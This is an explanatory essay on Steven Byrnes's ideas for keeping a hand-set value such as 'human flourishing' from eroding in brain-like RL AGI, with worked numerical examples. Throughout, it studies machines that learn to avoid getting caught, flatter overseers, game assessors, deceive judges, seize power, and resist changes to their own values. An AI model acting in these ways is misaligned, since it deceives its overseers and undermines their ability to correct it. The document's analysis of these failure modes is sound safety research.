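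Byrnes doubts that the intended desire, "don't be misleading", is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the machine to model what the other person believes. He is fairly sure the machine would learn the second desire first, because it is tied directly to something the person visibly does, which is get annoyed. If so, the machine would be learning the wrong desire from the first update, and stopping the updates early would not help. He expects other standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, to fail for the same reason.

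The argument applies mainly to values learned from reward. Designers who set a value by hand do not depend on the order in which reward would have taught it, but they do have to worry about the machine's other existing values. If it has learned a value of 150 for not getting caught, stopping all value updates preserves both that value and the 100 set by hand for flourishing.

Setting all the other values to zero first would remove the competing value. But if learning then stops, habits such as charging the battery can never regain their value. Designers could delay the stop until useful habits had formed, but they would need another way to protect the hand-set value of 100 in the meantime, since seven visits are enough to bring it below 50.

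They also have limited freedom over timing. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes hopes that the machine will understand human flourishing long before it is willing and able to undermine its designers' plans, and he wants the edit to happen in that interval. A machine that still needs months of practice to form good habits may become willing and able to undermine those plans before the habits have formed.

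### Freezing only the chosen value

A more selective change is to set the learning rate to zero for human flourishing and leave it at 0.1 for everything else. The value of flourishing then stays at 100 permanently, which appears to meet Byrnes's first condition.

Suppose, as before, that the machine thinks about flourishing only in connection with its laboratory, which starts at 0. The thought scores 100, no reward arrives, and the error is −100. Flourishing cannot change, so the laboratory alone absorbs the correction and falls to −10. On the second visit the thought scores 90 and the laboratory falls to −19. After n visits the laboratory's value is

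−100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

and the whole thought scores 100 × 0.9ⁿ. That is about 35 after 10 visits and about 10 after 22, exactly the path that the value of an unprotected concept follows when it appears alone. In the end the laboratory stands at −100 and the thought scores 0. The designers can inspect the value of flourishing whenever they like and find it intact, but it no longer has any influence on what the machine does in the laboratory.

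Freezing still helps. Without it, both values would have fallen together, and the thought's score would have been about 11 after 10 visits. More importantly, a frozen value still applies in full in new settings. The first time the machine thinks about flourishing in a hospital, the thought scores 100, whereas an unfrozen value would have dropped to 50 by then.

Variety in the machine's thoughts also helps a frozen value keep influencing its choices, although it speeds up the loss of an unfrozen one. Suppose half of the machine's thoughts about the laboratory include flourishing, half do not, and neither kind brings reward. The thoughts with flourishing push the laboratory's value down and the others push it back up, so it hovers around −50. A thought of the laboratory then scores 50 with flourishing and −50 without it. The difference is still 100, so the machine would still prefer the thought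 with flourishing.

This protection fails if the other thoughts have their own distinguishing concept. Suppose the machine always thinks about maintenance when it thinks about the laboratory without flourishing. The value of the laboratory can then fall to −100 while the value of maintenance rises to 100. Both kinds of thought then score 0, which matches the rewards, and the machine is indifferent between helping people flourish and doing maintenance.

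In general, the other values can completely cancel a frozen value if, across the thoughts the machine actually has, the frozen concept's activity equals some weighted sum of other concepts' activities. In the example, flourishing is active exactly when the laboratory is active and maintenance is not. A machine with millions of concepts and a limited daily routine would probably have many such combinations, and it would keep forming new ones because the algorithm that learns about the world is still running. If it learned to represent "people thriving" separately from "human flourishing", and the two were always active together, the new concept's value would start at 0 and fall to −100.

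A frozen value can also be outweighed without being cancelled. Suppose the reward function gives a reward of 15 at every moment in which people approve of the machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting approval has a value of 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150. A plan for flourishing scores at most 100, so the machine chooses approval, which it might be able to get just by flattering people.

Byrnes's first condition therefore has little effect without the second. A desire can keep its assigned strength while other values cancel or outweigh it, so designers who want the desire to guide the machine have to limit those other values too.

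### Limiting the other values

With a hand-set value, Byrnes expects designers to let the machine keep updating its desires indefinitely and to limit only how strong those desires get. His wording rules out strong rival desires, but the laboratory example shows that designers must also rule out strong aversions, since valuing the laboratory at −100 does as much damage as valuing approval at 150.

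Suppose designers freeze flourishing at 100 and keep every other value between −κ and κ, with κ = 10. If the laboratory is the only companion, its value stops falling at −10 and the thought settles at 90, which is a large improvement. But thoughts usually contain more than two concepts. With four companions, each falls to −10 and the thought settles at 60. With ten, the companions cancel the hand-set value completely. With 20, they cancel it when each has fallen only to −5, so none reaches the limit. In general, n companions can cancel up to nκ.

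The limit must therefore apply to the combined value of all the other concepts in a thought. If that total always stays between −K and K, a thought about flourishing scores at least 100 − K. To guarantee that the machine prefers it to any thought without flourishing, which can score up to K, designers need

100 − K > K

so K must be below 50. Everything else that the machine cares about, taken together, must never reach half the strength of the chosen value. This is a stricter condition than "no other desire can become comparably strong" suggests at first reading.

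Much depends on how a brain-like machine would combine values. In his sketch of the moon-lover, Byrnes suggests a weighted average, in which the weights reflect attention and add up to 1. A crowd of companions then has to share whatever attention flourishing does not get, so their number no longer matters and a limit on each separate value is enough to bound their total effect. If flourishing gets a share a of the attention, the thought scores at least

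100a − κ(1 − a)

With κ = 10, this score is above 10, the highest a rival can reach, whenever flourishing gets more than about 18% of the attention. A rival could still score higher in plans where flourishing is only a minor consideration.

The same difference affects the values of useful habits. A step that reliably leads to a thought worth 100 acquires a value of 90 when γ is 0.9, and the step before it acquires 81. If values add up, a plan that combines both steps scores 171 without involving flourishing, and the machine may start collecting means instead of pursuing the end. If values are averaged, the plan scores between 81 and 90, so flourishing still scores higher. Byrnes hoped that means would end up with less value than the goal they serve, which is more likely under averaging.

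A tight limit makes the machine's preferences coarser. If no single value can exceed 10, steps that would otherwise be worth 90 and 81 are both valued at 10, and the machine no longer favors the better one by habit. It might also treat a serious injury to its body as barely worse than a scratch, so it would have to reason explicitly that it should avoid the injury.

Making all innate rewards smaller, as an alternative to a hard limit, would weaken a competing reward such as approval but would not prevent cancellation. The laboratory's value fell to −100 even in a world with no rewards, because the false prediction came from the hand-set value itself.

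### Pulling the value back towards its setting

Instead of freezing the value, designers could let it move and keep pulling it back. Each update then has two parts, the usual correction and a pull of strength λ towards the original setting:

w ← w + α(0 − w) + λ(100 − w)

Here w is the value of flourishing, and the 0 stands for the reward that never comes. The value stops changing when the two parts balance, which happens at

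w = 100 × λ/(α + λ)

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a pull λ of 0.05 toward the value set by hand, the value settles at about 33, a third of where it was set. It settles at half if the pull is as strong as the learning rate, and at 90% if the pull is nine times as strong.

This assumes that the pull acts only when the concept is active. If it acts all the time, a concept that is rarely active has time to recover. With the same α and λ, a concept that is active at one moment in ten recovers to about 86 before each activation. Regular resetting, like the resetting Wentworth proposes for his search, has a comparable effect. If designers restore the value to 100 after every ten visits, it falls to 35 before each reset and averages about 65 over the ten.

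This method also fails when the concept has a companion, and the failure is harder to notice. If the designers pull only flourishing back, the laboratory's value keeps falling until the thought scores 0 and no error remains to oppose the pull. The value of flourishing then returns to 100 and the laboratory's goes to −100, as under freezing. Designers watching only the value of flourishing would see it dip and recover, and might conclude that the pull had worked.

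They can prevent this by pulling the companions back towards 0 with the same strength. The laboratory then cannot sink far enough to cancel the value completely, although it still cancels a good part of it. With α = 0.1, the thoughts settle at these scores:

| Strength of the pull λ | Flourishing alone | With one companion | With nine companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 33 | 9 |
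| 0.9 | 90 | 82 | 47 |

When a thought contains the concept and m others, the score is 100 × λ/[λ + (m + 1)α]. Every active concept takes part in the correction, so learning is faster when a thought contains more of them, while the strength of the pull stays the same.

A pull on every value also holds back values that the machine should learn. If something reliably brings a reward of 30 and a pull of 0.05 draws its value towards 0, the value settles at 20. With a pull of 0.9, it settles at 3, so the pull has nearly the same effect as stopping all value updates. A weak pull interferes less with learning but lets most of the false value erode.

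One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* raised a related objection, that the title's two terms imply a safe middle between too much updating and too little, when a machine can have both problems at once. If a value settles at 33, for example, two thirds of what the designers wanted has gone, and reward is still shaping the machine's other desires, only more slowly.

### Why a limit on behaviour is a different remedy

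Developers of language models already use a pull towards a reference, but they apply it to behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments and supplies the reward. Its predictions are reliable only for answers similar to those people have judged. Training therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

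reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. β sets the weight of the penalty. If the reference model answers a request politely 90% of the time and curtly 10%, and the new model does each half the time, the divergence is about 0.51. If the probabilities have not changed, it is 0.

Byrnes considers this generally unrelated to his patch, because this keeps behaviour from changing, while the patch is meant to keep desires from changing. He admits that the difference is fuzzy and controversial for models trained by RLHF, but thinks it is perfectly clear for brain-like AGI. His example is his own wish to visit Paris, which exists in his brain and may affect what he does one day, although he has never been there.

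In the test case, a penalty on behaviour can fail to reflect a change in the machine's value for flourishing, and it can also rise when that value has not changed. If the machine has had no opportunity to help anyone, the value could fall from 100 to 10 without any change in behaviour, and the penalty would stay at 0. A machine whose value remained at 100 might invent a way of curing a disease that no reference model would have tried, and the penalty would rise.

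Byrnes wants to allow such inventions. He expects that an AGI will have to devise and carry out unusual strategies on its own, because he sees no other way for it to compete with, or prevent, unrestricted rogue AGIs. This rules out any scheme that keeps an AGI's behaviour close to its past behaviour. Someone who does not expect rogue AGIs could reasonably accept a limit on behaviour as an additional safeguard, but the limit would not keep the hand-set value from eroding.

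### Updating only in chosen situations

The remaining option is gating, in which designers let the machine update its values only in some situations. For example, they might allow updates only during supervised sessions, when people can check that the machine has earned its reward legitimately. Byrnes thinks something similar helps explain human compassion, which people learn around others and don't unlearn when alone, though he places that gate in a learned part of the reward system.

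Allowing updates only during supervised sessions slows the loss of a hand-set value that no reward supports, but does not prevent it. If one visit in a hundred falls within a supervised session, the 22 updates that lower the value from 100 to about 10 take 2,200 visits instead of 22. To preserve the value, the designers would have to ensure that thoughts about flourishing bring enough reward during those sessions, which would mean changing the reward after all.

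They could instead block every value update whenever flourishing is active. This works better than freezing because the false prediction then cannot change any value. In the test case, the laboratory stays at 0, and so does "people thriving", since it is never active without flourishing. Thoughts about flourishing still score 100 in every setting.

The machine can also still learn to value useful steps if it takes them before it thinks about flourishing. If charging the battery is regularly followed by a thought with a value of 100, charging gains a value of 90. But so does anything else that regularly comes just before such a thought, whether or not it helps anyone. For example, the machine might come to value opening a book about human flourishing as much as running a clinic.

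This gate does not affect rival desires. The machine can still learn to value approval in thoughts that have nothing to do with flourishing, and approval with a value of 150 would still outweigh flourishing. Values learned elsewhere can also carry over into thoughts about flourishing. If bad experiences during maintenance have given the laboratory a value of −120, the thought of flourishing in the laboratory scores −20, and the gate prevents the machine from correcting that score. Gating therefore needs Byrnes's second condition as much as freezing does.

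Gating also depends on a detector that recognises when the concept is active. If the machine has a hundred thoughts about flourishing a day and the detector misses 2% of them, two updates a day get through. For the concept on its own, the value would then fall to about 10 in 11 days at a learning rate of 0.1, or in a little over three years at a rate of 0.001.

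## The view that the reward should depend on the concept

The remedies so far try to protect a value that experience contradicts. Designers could instead change the experience, so that thoughts about human flourishing bring the reward that the hand-set value predicts. Similarly, a false five-star rating in your notebook would last if the restaurant hired a better cook. A concept-based reward can depend on either the machine's thoughts or a judge's assessment of the world.

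### From labelled videos to a reward

A reader pointed out to Byrnes that a simple rule can check for sugar on the tongue, but nobody knows how to pick out "human flourishing" in a learned world model. Byrnes replied with a method he called lousy but gave more than zero chance of working. It relies on a thought assessor, a learned model that scores the current thought on one dimension. He believes such assessors trigger reactions in people like goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Designers would choose the dimensions for a machine.

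The machine would watch online videos while people marked, second by second, the moments that show good examples of human flourishing or in which someone says "human flourishing". The assessor would be trained with these marks as the correct answers, which would strengthen its links to whichever concepts are active at the marked moments. Byrnes expects the strongest link to be with flourishing itself, and weaker ones with related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The designers would then put the machine to work and reward each thought in proportion to the score the assessor gives it.

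In the latest revision of the proposal, from January 2026, Byrnes suggests freezing the assessors when the labelled videos stop. He isn't sure this would work, because the machine's world model would keep changing and a frozen assessor could end up responding to something its designers never meant. The machine might have to return to labelled videos from time to time to keep the assessors up to date.

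The reader objected that as the machine grew more capable, people would need more and more time to check its plans. Byrnes answered that people would label only videos, never the plans. That saves work, but nobody would notice if the assessor misjudged a new kind of plan. Byrnes agreed when the reader raised this problem.

Videos suit some concepts better than others. A clip of Alice deceiving Bob shows the machine what deception by other people looks like, but designers mainly want the machine to dislike deceiving anyone itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and has only a vague idea of how to solve it. Designers could let the machine act and then label what it did, but this is dangerous, and the labels could not distinguish lying from getting caught lying. Flourishing is easier because designers want the machine to care about other people's flourishing.

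### Why a matching reward stops the erosion

In the test case from the previous section, flourishing has a value of 100, the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing of value follows the thought. If the thought now brings a reward of 100, the prediction error is

100 + 0 − 100 = 0

and the value stays the same however often the machine has the thought.

The reward also restores the value after it drops. If some bad experiences lower the value to 60, the next error is +40 and the value rises to 64. It reaches about 86 after ten visits and 96 after 22. The reward would also have built up the value without any edit. From a start of 0, the value would reach 65 after ten visits and 90 after 22. So the edit lets the machine start with a higher value, but the reward determines where the value ends up. A reward of 60 would eventually bring it to 60, whatever number the designers had set.

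Setting the value by hand can still matter. With a learning rate of 0.001, the value would otherwise take about 2,300 visits to climb from 0 to 90, and in the meantime the machine would act on its other values.

Designers also have to allow for how long a thought lasts. To give a lasting thought a value of 100 with a discount factor of 0.9, they would need to give a reward of 10 at every moment. A reward of 100 at every moment would raise the value to 1,000.

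A matching reward also prevents the cancellation that made freezing the value so weak. When the machine thinks of flourishing in the laboratory, it now receives exactly the reward it predicted, so the laboratory's value stays at 0 instead of falling to −100.

However, the machine's values now depend on the assessor, which may also respond to things other than flourishing. If the assessor gives flourishing a score of 1 and happiness without flourishing a score of 0.4, thoughts of happiness bring a reward of 40. In time, happiness acquires a value of 40 that the designers never chose.

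Why would designers with a good assessor need reward at all? Byrnes raised a similar question when a reader recommended some proposals for safe goals. He asked why someone who could express the right motivation perfectly in code shouldn't delete the reinforcement learning and build that motivation straight into the planner. One reason to keep the reward is that it lets the machine keep learning useful habits that nobody listed in advance.

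### When innate rewards pull the other way

A concept-based reward is added to the machine's other rewards, which can outweigh it. Suppose helping people outdoors brings a reward of 3 because the machine is thinking about flourishing, and an innate penalty of 5 because of the cold. The total is −2, so the machine drops the thought and goes back inside.

Whether the value of flourishing survives depends on the machine's other experiences. If it sometimes experiences cold without flourishing and flourishing without cold, learning can separate the two and settle on 3 for flourishing and −5 for cold. The chosen value then survives, but cold outweighs it whenever the two occur together. If they always occur together, learning cannot separate their effects. The values start at 3 for flourishing and 0 for cold, and each falls by 2.5, leaving flourishing at 0.5 and cold at −2.5.

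A machine might endure the cold to get a later reward, depending on how heavily it discounts the future. If ten moments at −2 lead to a lasting reward of 3 per moment, the plan is worth about −2.6 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 252 with a factor of 0.99. With the same rewards, the machine would therefore give up in the first case and continue in the second.

Designers could remove the conflict by replacing the innate rewards. Byrnes considers basing the reward function purely on a single assessor of whether a thought or plan will lead to human flourishing, and he finds it fairly plausible that this would make the machine plan for flourishing. The penalty of 5 for cold would disappear, as would any penalty for damage, so the machine would have to learn from experience or reasoning that it cannot help anyone if its body is broken. A knowledgeable machine could probably work this out,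 but one that has learned little might damage itself first.

Designers who keep the innate rewards can try to outweigh them with a larger concept reward. Raising the concept reward from 3 to 8 turns the total from −2 into +3. But to outweigh the innate rewards in every conflict, designers would need to know in advance how large the competing rewards can be, including those the machine hasn't discovered yet. A concept reward large enough to outweigh all of them would also make the machine ignore warnings about its own safety.

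A more flexible design gives the concept its own reward channel and value function. Neuroscientists have proposed such an arrangement for the brain under the name "reward bases". Food and water, for instance, would each have a separate value function, and thirst would increase the weight on water without any relearning. For the machine, the two prediction errors would be

concept error = r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

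innate error = r_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s)

and the total value would be w_c V_c + w_i V_i. Here r_c and r_i are the concept reward and the innate reward, V_c and V_i are the values learned from them, and w_c and w_i are weights that designers can adjust. In the example, V_c is 3 and V_i is −5. With both weights at 1, the thought still scores −2. If the designers double w_c, it scores 6 − 5 = 1, and the machine goes out to help at once.

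Separate channels do not by themselves make the value more durable. With both weights at 1 and equal learning rates, the two errors add up to the error of a single value function, so the total value changes in the same way. If the concept's channel contains no reward, a hand-set value of 100 in that channel falls to 35 after ten visits, as before. Separate channels do let designers see what each reward is responsible for, change the weights later, or limit learning in one channel without affecting the other. But changing the weights also changes the machine's behaviour, and the values in both channels must then adjust to the rewards that the new behaviour brings.

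Byrnes also wants to keep several scores separate. Besides an assessor for the task, he suggests separate assessors for being helpful, not deceiving anyone, not hurting anyone and not tampering with the machine's own motivation. He thinks simply adding up their scores would probably be a mistake. A plan that scores 10 on each of three dimensions totals 30, while a plan that scores 0 on two and 100 on the third totals 100. If no dimension can contribute more than 10, the totals become 30 and 10. He would use a rule like this, with diminishing returns on each dimension and perhaps a minimum acceptable score.

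### Imagining flourishing and bringing it about

A reward for thinking about flourishing differs from a reward for causing it. If the assessor responds as strongly to an imagined scene as to a real one, the machine can get the full reward by imagining flourishing without causing any.

Suppose a vivid thought of flourishing gives a reward of 10 per moment, whether the scene is real or imagined. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless daydream is worth 100. A real project that needs 20 moments of dull preparation, with a reward of 2 each, before it gives a lasting 10 per moment is worth about 30. A higher discount factor narrows the gap in relative terms but cannot reverse it, because the daydream already gives the maximum reward at every moment. Ordinary daydreams lose their appeal with repetition, as the remembered massage did because no real massage followed. This daydream would keep its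 appeal because each repetition brings a real reward.

The ranking changes if imagined scenes bring less reward than scenes the machine believes to be real. When imagining brings a reward of 2 instead of 10, the daydream is worth 20 and the project is still worth about 30. Byrnes describes a difference of this kind in people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Fear of a spider that may jump out is real and unpleasant, he notes, but the actual spider is generally worse.

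A machine rewarded for its beliefs has a different incentive, to believe whatever is pleasant. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes considers whether the machine would alter itself to believe falsely that people were flourishing, and thinks it would not. He argues that someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to destroy it would not choose to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because deceiving themselves would be a terrible plan by their present values. A commenter replied that humans fail to resist this kind of self-deception all the time.

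The commenter's point is stronger when belief itself brings reward. Byrnes's moon-lover deliberately compares two plans and can use foresight to avoid the bad one. But reward can also shape habits of attention that nobody deliberately chooses. Byrnes himself writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people constantly decide, largely without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the choice depends substantially on which feels better. A machine penalised whenever it thought about people in distress could likewise learn to think about them less.

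Designers could avoid both problems by rewarding only outcomes that an outside judge confirms. Daydreams and false beliefs would earn nothing unless they changed what the judge saw. But the machine could earn the reward by deceiving the judge, and a private thought about flourishing would earn no reward. The concept's value would erode during long periods of planning unless the later reward was large enough to make up for the loss.

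Reward for imagining can also be useful. Byrnes proposes that people have an innate "Approval Reward", which they get when someone they admire thinks well of them. They get a weaker version just by imagining that person's reaction, and he would not be surprised if a sociable person did this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is part of what people call pride. If he is right, a person who values honesty can get some reward for telling the truth even when nobody is there to praise it. That would help the value last through long periods without praise from others.

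### Compassion for people who are absent

Byrnes argues more broadly that any safe reward function will have to depend on what the machine is thinking. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The laboratory machine that came to value breaking rules without being noticed had a behaviorist reward function.

He contrasts this with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button that will save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien, who is so far away that he and the alien can never affect each other. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until on the tenth day the button would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.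 He says that thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers an innate penalty as real as the one for stubbing a toe. A machine with a behaviorist reward function would receive no such penalty.

The example describes what one person expects he would do, and people differ in how far their sympathy extends. Byrnes notes that some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. He claims that thought-dependent rewards are necessary if designers use reinforcement learning at all, but not that every such reward makes a machine safer. Curiosity also depends on thoughts, and he believes it makes the problem worse.

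The hard part is explaining how an innate rule could respond to aliens a person has never seen. Byrnes offers an account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, human movement and touch. When one fires, it switches on an innate signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species).

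A learned model, which he calls a short-term predictor, takes the person's thoughts as input and is trained to predict that flag. During a conversation with a friend, the detectors supply the correct answer, and the predictor learns which concepts go with the presence of a person. When the friend leaves, the learning rate drops to zero, but the predictor keeps running. A later thought about the friend activates some of the same concepts, so the predictor can switch on the flag even though nobody else is in the room.

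The closed gate keeps the predictor's score for the thought of the friend the same until the next meeting. Otherwise, every absence would train the predictor toward 0, and it would unlearn that score just as the machine unlearns an unsupported value.

To turn this into compassion, the brain must distinguish the other person's feelings from its own. Byrnes suggests that the flag briefly cuts off attention to signals from the observer's own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that instant is then probably a model of what the other person feels. The innate circuitry can respond to it with reward or penalty, so that a friend's pleasure feels pleasant and a friend's pain feels unpleasant. This step is hard to check by introspection because attention can shift for a fraction of a second without the observer noticing.

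Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the changes in attention, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion. He does not know where in the brain the flag is. He suggests that researchers look for it by locating one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, and examining where it sends signals. Until someone does this, the gate is a hypothesis about people and a design idea for machines.

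The account nevertheless makes an important distinction between generalisation in the value function and generalisation in the reward function's inputs. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a spider and then loses sight of it. If only the value function had learned to treat the hidden spider as bad, it would soon unlearn this because no further penalty followed, and people could make themselves feel better by closing their eyes. If a predictor that feeds into the reward function has generalised from the visible spider to the hidden one, the person still receives a real penalty, so the value function's estimate remains correct. A value set by hand is part of the value function, so it needs reward to support it. A thought assessor can supply that reward, provided that its own learning pauses when the correct answer is unavailable.

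In 2025 Byrnes took this as a sign that pausing some kinds of learning was part of what makes people kind. A year later, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he wrote that he had overstated the connection. A pause preserves whatever came before it and by itself leads to things like phobias and caution. He now thinks the important factor in the Omega case is that the reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering.

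### When a learned reaction confirms itself

The predictor's output can set off the very reaction it predicts. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and describes it as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He models the final signal as a weighted average of what the hardwired circuitry reports and what the predictor guesses:

signal = w × report + (1 − w) × guess

The brain then uses the signal to correct the guess. The error is the signal minus the guess, which works out as

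error = w × (report − guess)

The weight w is close to 1 when the hardwired circuitry has good evidence, as when someone thirsty feels water on the tongue, and close to 0 when someone works on a maths problem in their head. At w = 0 the guess is itself the signal, so nothing corrects it. Between 0 and 1, a smaller w makes learning slower. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w = 0.1, a false prediction fades only as fast as it would with a learning rate of 0.01 and w = 1.

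This applies only while a thought stays the same. When one thought follows another, value still spreads between them, as in the earlier example of two alternating thoughts.

A frozen assessor whose score serves as the reward works like a predictor with w = 0. Anything it scores highly brings reward, and nothing outside the assessor can show that a score was wrong. Labelled videos raise w for a while, but between sessions the assessor's mistakes last as long as its correct judgments. If it learned to score smiling actors in advertisements highly, the machine would keep receiving reward for thinking about them.

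Retraining also has to use the right examples. In a speculative exchange about geese in the comments on *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13*, a commenter wondered whether an assessor for filial imprinting, the attachment of a young bird to its parent, might gradually drift and start responding to patterns in noise. Another possibility discussed there was that the mechanism switches off in adolescence and a different drive takes over. People may need outside correction as well. Byrnes considers the worry that pride and kindness depend on occasional real contact, because some people go astray when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. He is unsure how general this is. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew, for example, stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years with plenty of power in Singapore.

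### The danger of rewarding the wrong thing

The main objection to concept-based reward is specification gaming, since the reward that keeps the hand-set value from eroding also trains the machine to exploit the assessor's mistakes. Suppose the assessor scores a future in which real people live well at 0.90 and some strange alternative at 0.97. If the maximum reward is 100, the machine gets 90 for the future the designers wanted and 97 for the alternative, so continued learning strengthens its preference for the alternative.

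Byrnes worries that no possible future would perfectly match the machine's concept of flourishing. The best available match might be a world in which the machine prevents human society from ever changing, or replaces people with an endless version of The Sims, a computer game about simulated households. He does not claim either would happen, and says it is very hard to predict what such a machine would do.

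A better planner is more likely to find a harmful plan that the assessor scores too highly. If one plan in a thousand is harmful but scores higher than any good plan, a planner that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and almost 100% with 10,000. An assessor can therefore perform well in tests with a weak planner and fail when a stronger one uses it.

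Better safeguards could reduce the danger. Byrnes would train one assessor to recognise what an ethical person might plausibly do. Because it would rate familiar kinds of conduct as good, it may handle strange plans better than a list of forbidden acts would. He also suggests assessing how a plan unfolds as well as how it ends. If the machine's goal were only that people end up in control, it could seize power now and return it later, which a goal of keeping them in control throughout would rule out. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when the assessors' ratings conflict in unusual ways or the machine is in an unfamiliar situation, and the machine could then treat the plan as bad. If this happened too often, the machine would never get anything done, and Byrnes expects that programmers would weaken the safeguard until it did.

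Byrnes has more hope for a combination of social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes a "Sympathy Reward" for believing that other people feel pleasure. He argues that this reward alone would lead a powerful machine to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward would push against this by making the machine take pride in respecting people's wishes. But a machine that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes replies that people often care how they would look to someone who doesn't exist and so can't be brainwashed, such as a cartoon character.

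Even so, the desire for pleasure might slowly win out as the machine shifted social norms towards accepting it. Byrnes thinks a machine with foresight could notice the drift and object. He also argues that there must be a strength of Sympathy Reward between too weak to matter and so strong that it overrides everything else, though he does not know what it is.

Finding the right strengths would take experiments. When a reader suggested searching for good reward functions in simulations of many interacting agents, Byrnes agreed that some settings are very hard to predict without trial and error. But he argued that theory has to come first, because a search cannot help if every reward function in its range leads to a dangerous machine. A machine that passed every test in a simulated society might also have learned compassion for other AIs but still be indifferent to people.

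## The view that a capable agent will protect the value itself

The remedies so far depend on designers, who must restrict the machine's learning or find a reward that supports the value. A capable machine might also help protect the value. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids certain experiences because they would change what it wants. He has always avoided cigarettes, for example, because he doesn't want to get addicted. A machine that valued human flourishing might likewise avoid anything that would make it lose that value.

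### Why an agent would refuse to change

The argument starts from the way Byrnes's machine scores each plan with its current values, even if the plan would change them. Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never tried. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly neutral about taking it, because reading about a reward does not train his value function the way receiving it would. A machine could similarly know that an activity would bring a lot of reward and still not want it.

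Now suppose the machine values human flourishing and understands that some experience would remove that value. It can predict that it would then stop working for flourishing and that fewer people would live well. A plan that includes the experience therefore scores badly by the machine's present values, so the machine avoids it. The moon-lover opposed the villain for the same reason, though here the threat is a change in the machine's own mind.

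Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a well-known version of this view in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a 2016 article on the explanatory website Arbital. A "consequentialist" here is an agent that chooses actions for their expected results. In the article's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to be murdered and expects the pill to lead to murders.

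In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would choose only self-modifications or successors that think similarly in that respect. Approving of the way it thinks now is not enough. An agent content with any good-enough result would approve of a successor like itself, but it might also approve of one that always wants more. So a machine content with a modest amount of flourishing might accept new values if it expected them to produce that amount.

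Byrnes describes a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because the project depends on his motivation. Byrnes considers this kind of refusal a very strong default for AGIs, since he thinks a machine with no desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as an AGI.

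### Aims that reach into the future

An agent does not protect a value that concerns only the present moment. One reader of Byrnes's post imagined walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. The walker dislikes the smell but does not object to wearing a mask that filters it out. The reader argued that the walker would not resist a plan to remove the dislike either, because the dislike responds only to a smell that is present. Someone who wanted to avoid smelly passages even when they could not smell them would have a reason to keep that preference.

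A value set by hand on "human flourishing" might only make the agent's current thought pleasant, which gives it no reason to prevent the loss of that pleasure later. The agent has a reason to protect the value only if it compares a future in which people flourish with one in which they don't, and recognises that its own motivation affects which one comes about.

The machine must also give the future enough weight to protect the value. Suppose an activity that it already values at 15 would end its interest in flourishing, and so prevent a result worth 100 that would come 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, that result is worth about 12 now, so the machine chooses the activity and loses its interest in flourishing. With a factor of 0.99, the result is worth about 82, so the machine refuses the activity.

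In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject a central step of the argument. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to one's ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. They hold that she is never irrational if she paints on the first day without pressing the button, then leaves the wall unfinished on the second because she no longer wants it blue.

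A critic who used this example in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argued that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is necessary to get one. Southan answered that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it, and that the paper does not predict what an AI would do. It argues only that rationality by itself does not require an agent to keep its goals.

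Another participant contrasted an agent that judges the future by its present values with one that judges each moment by the values it will have then. The second agent would want to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy. Byrnes's machine works like the first, because it scores plans with its present value function. Whether or not rationality requires it, such a machine will tend to reject a plan if it sees that the plan would remove one of its values about the future, but in practice it may not see this.

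### What the mathematics guarantees

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the argument precise. They modelled an agent that chooses an action at every step and can also replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. They concluded that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of such changes and judges the future by its current utility function. They describe a chess-playing agent that could replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. If it judged the future by the new goal, it would make the change and stop trying to win at chess.

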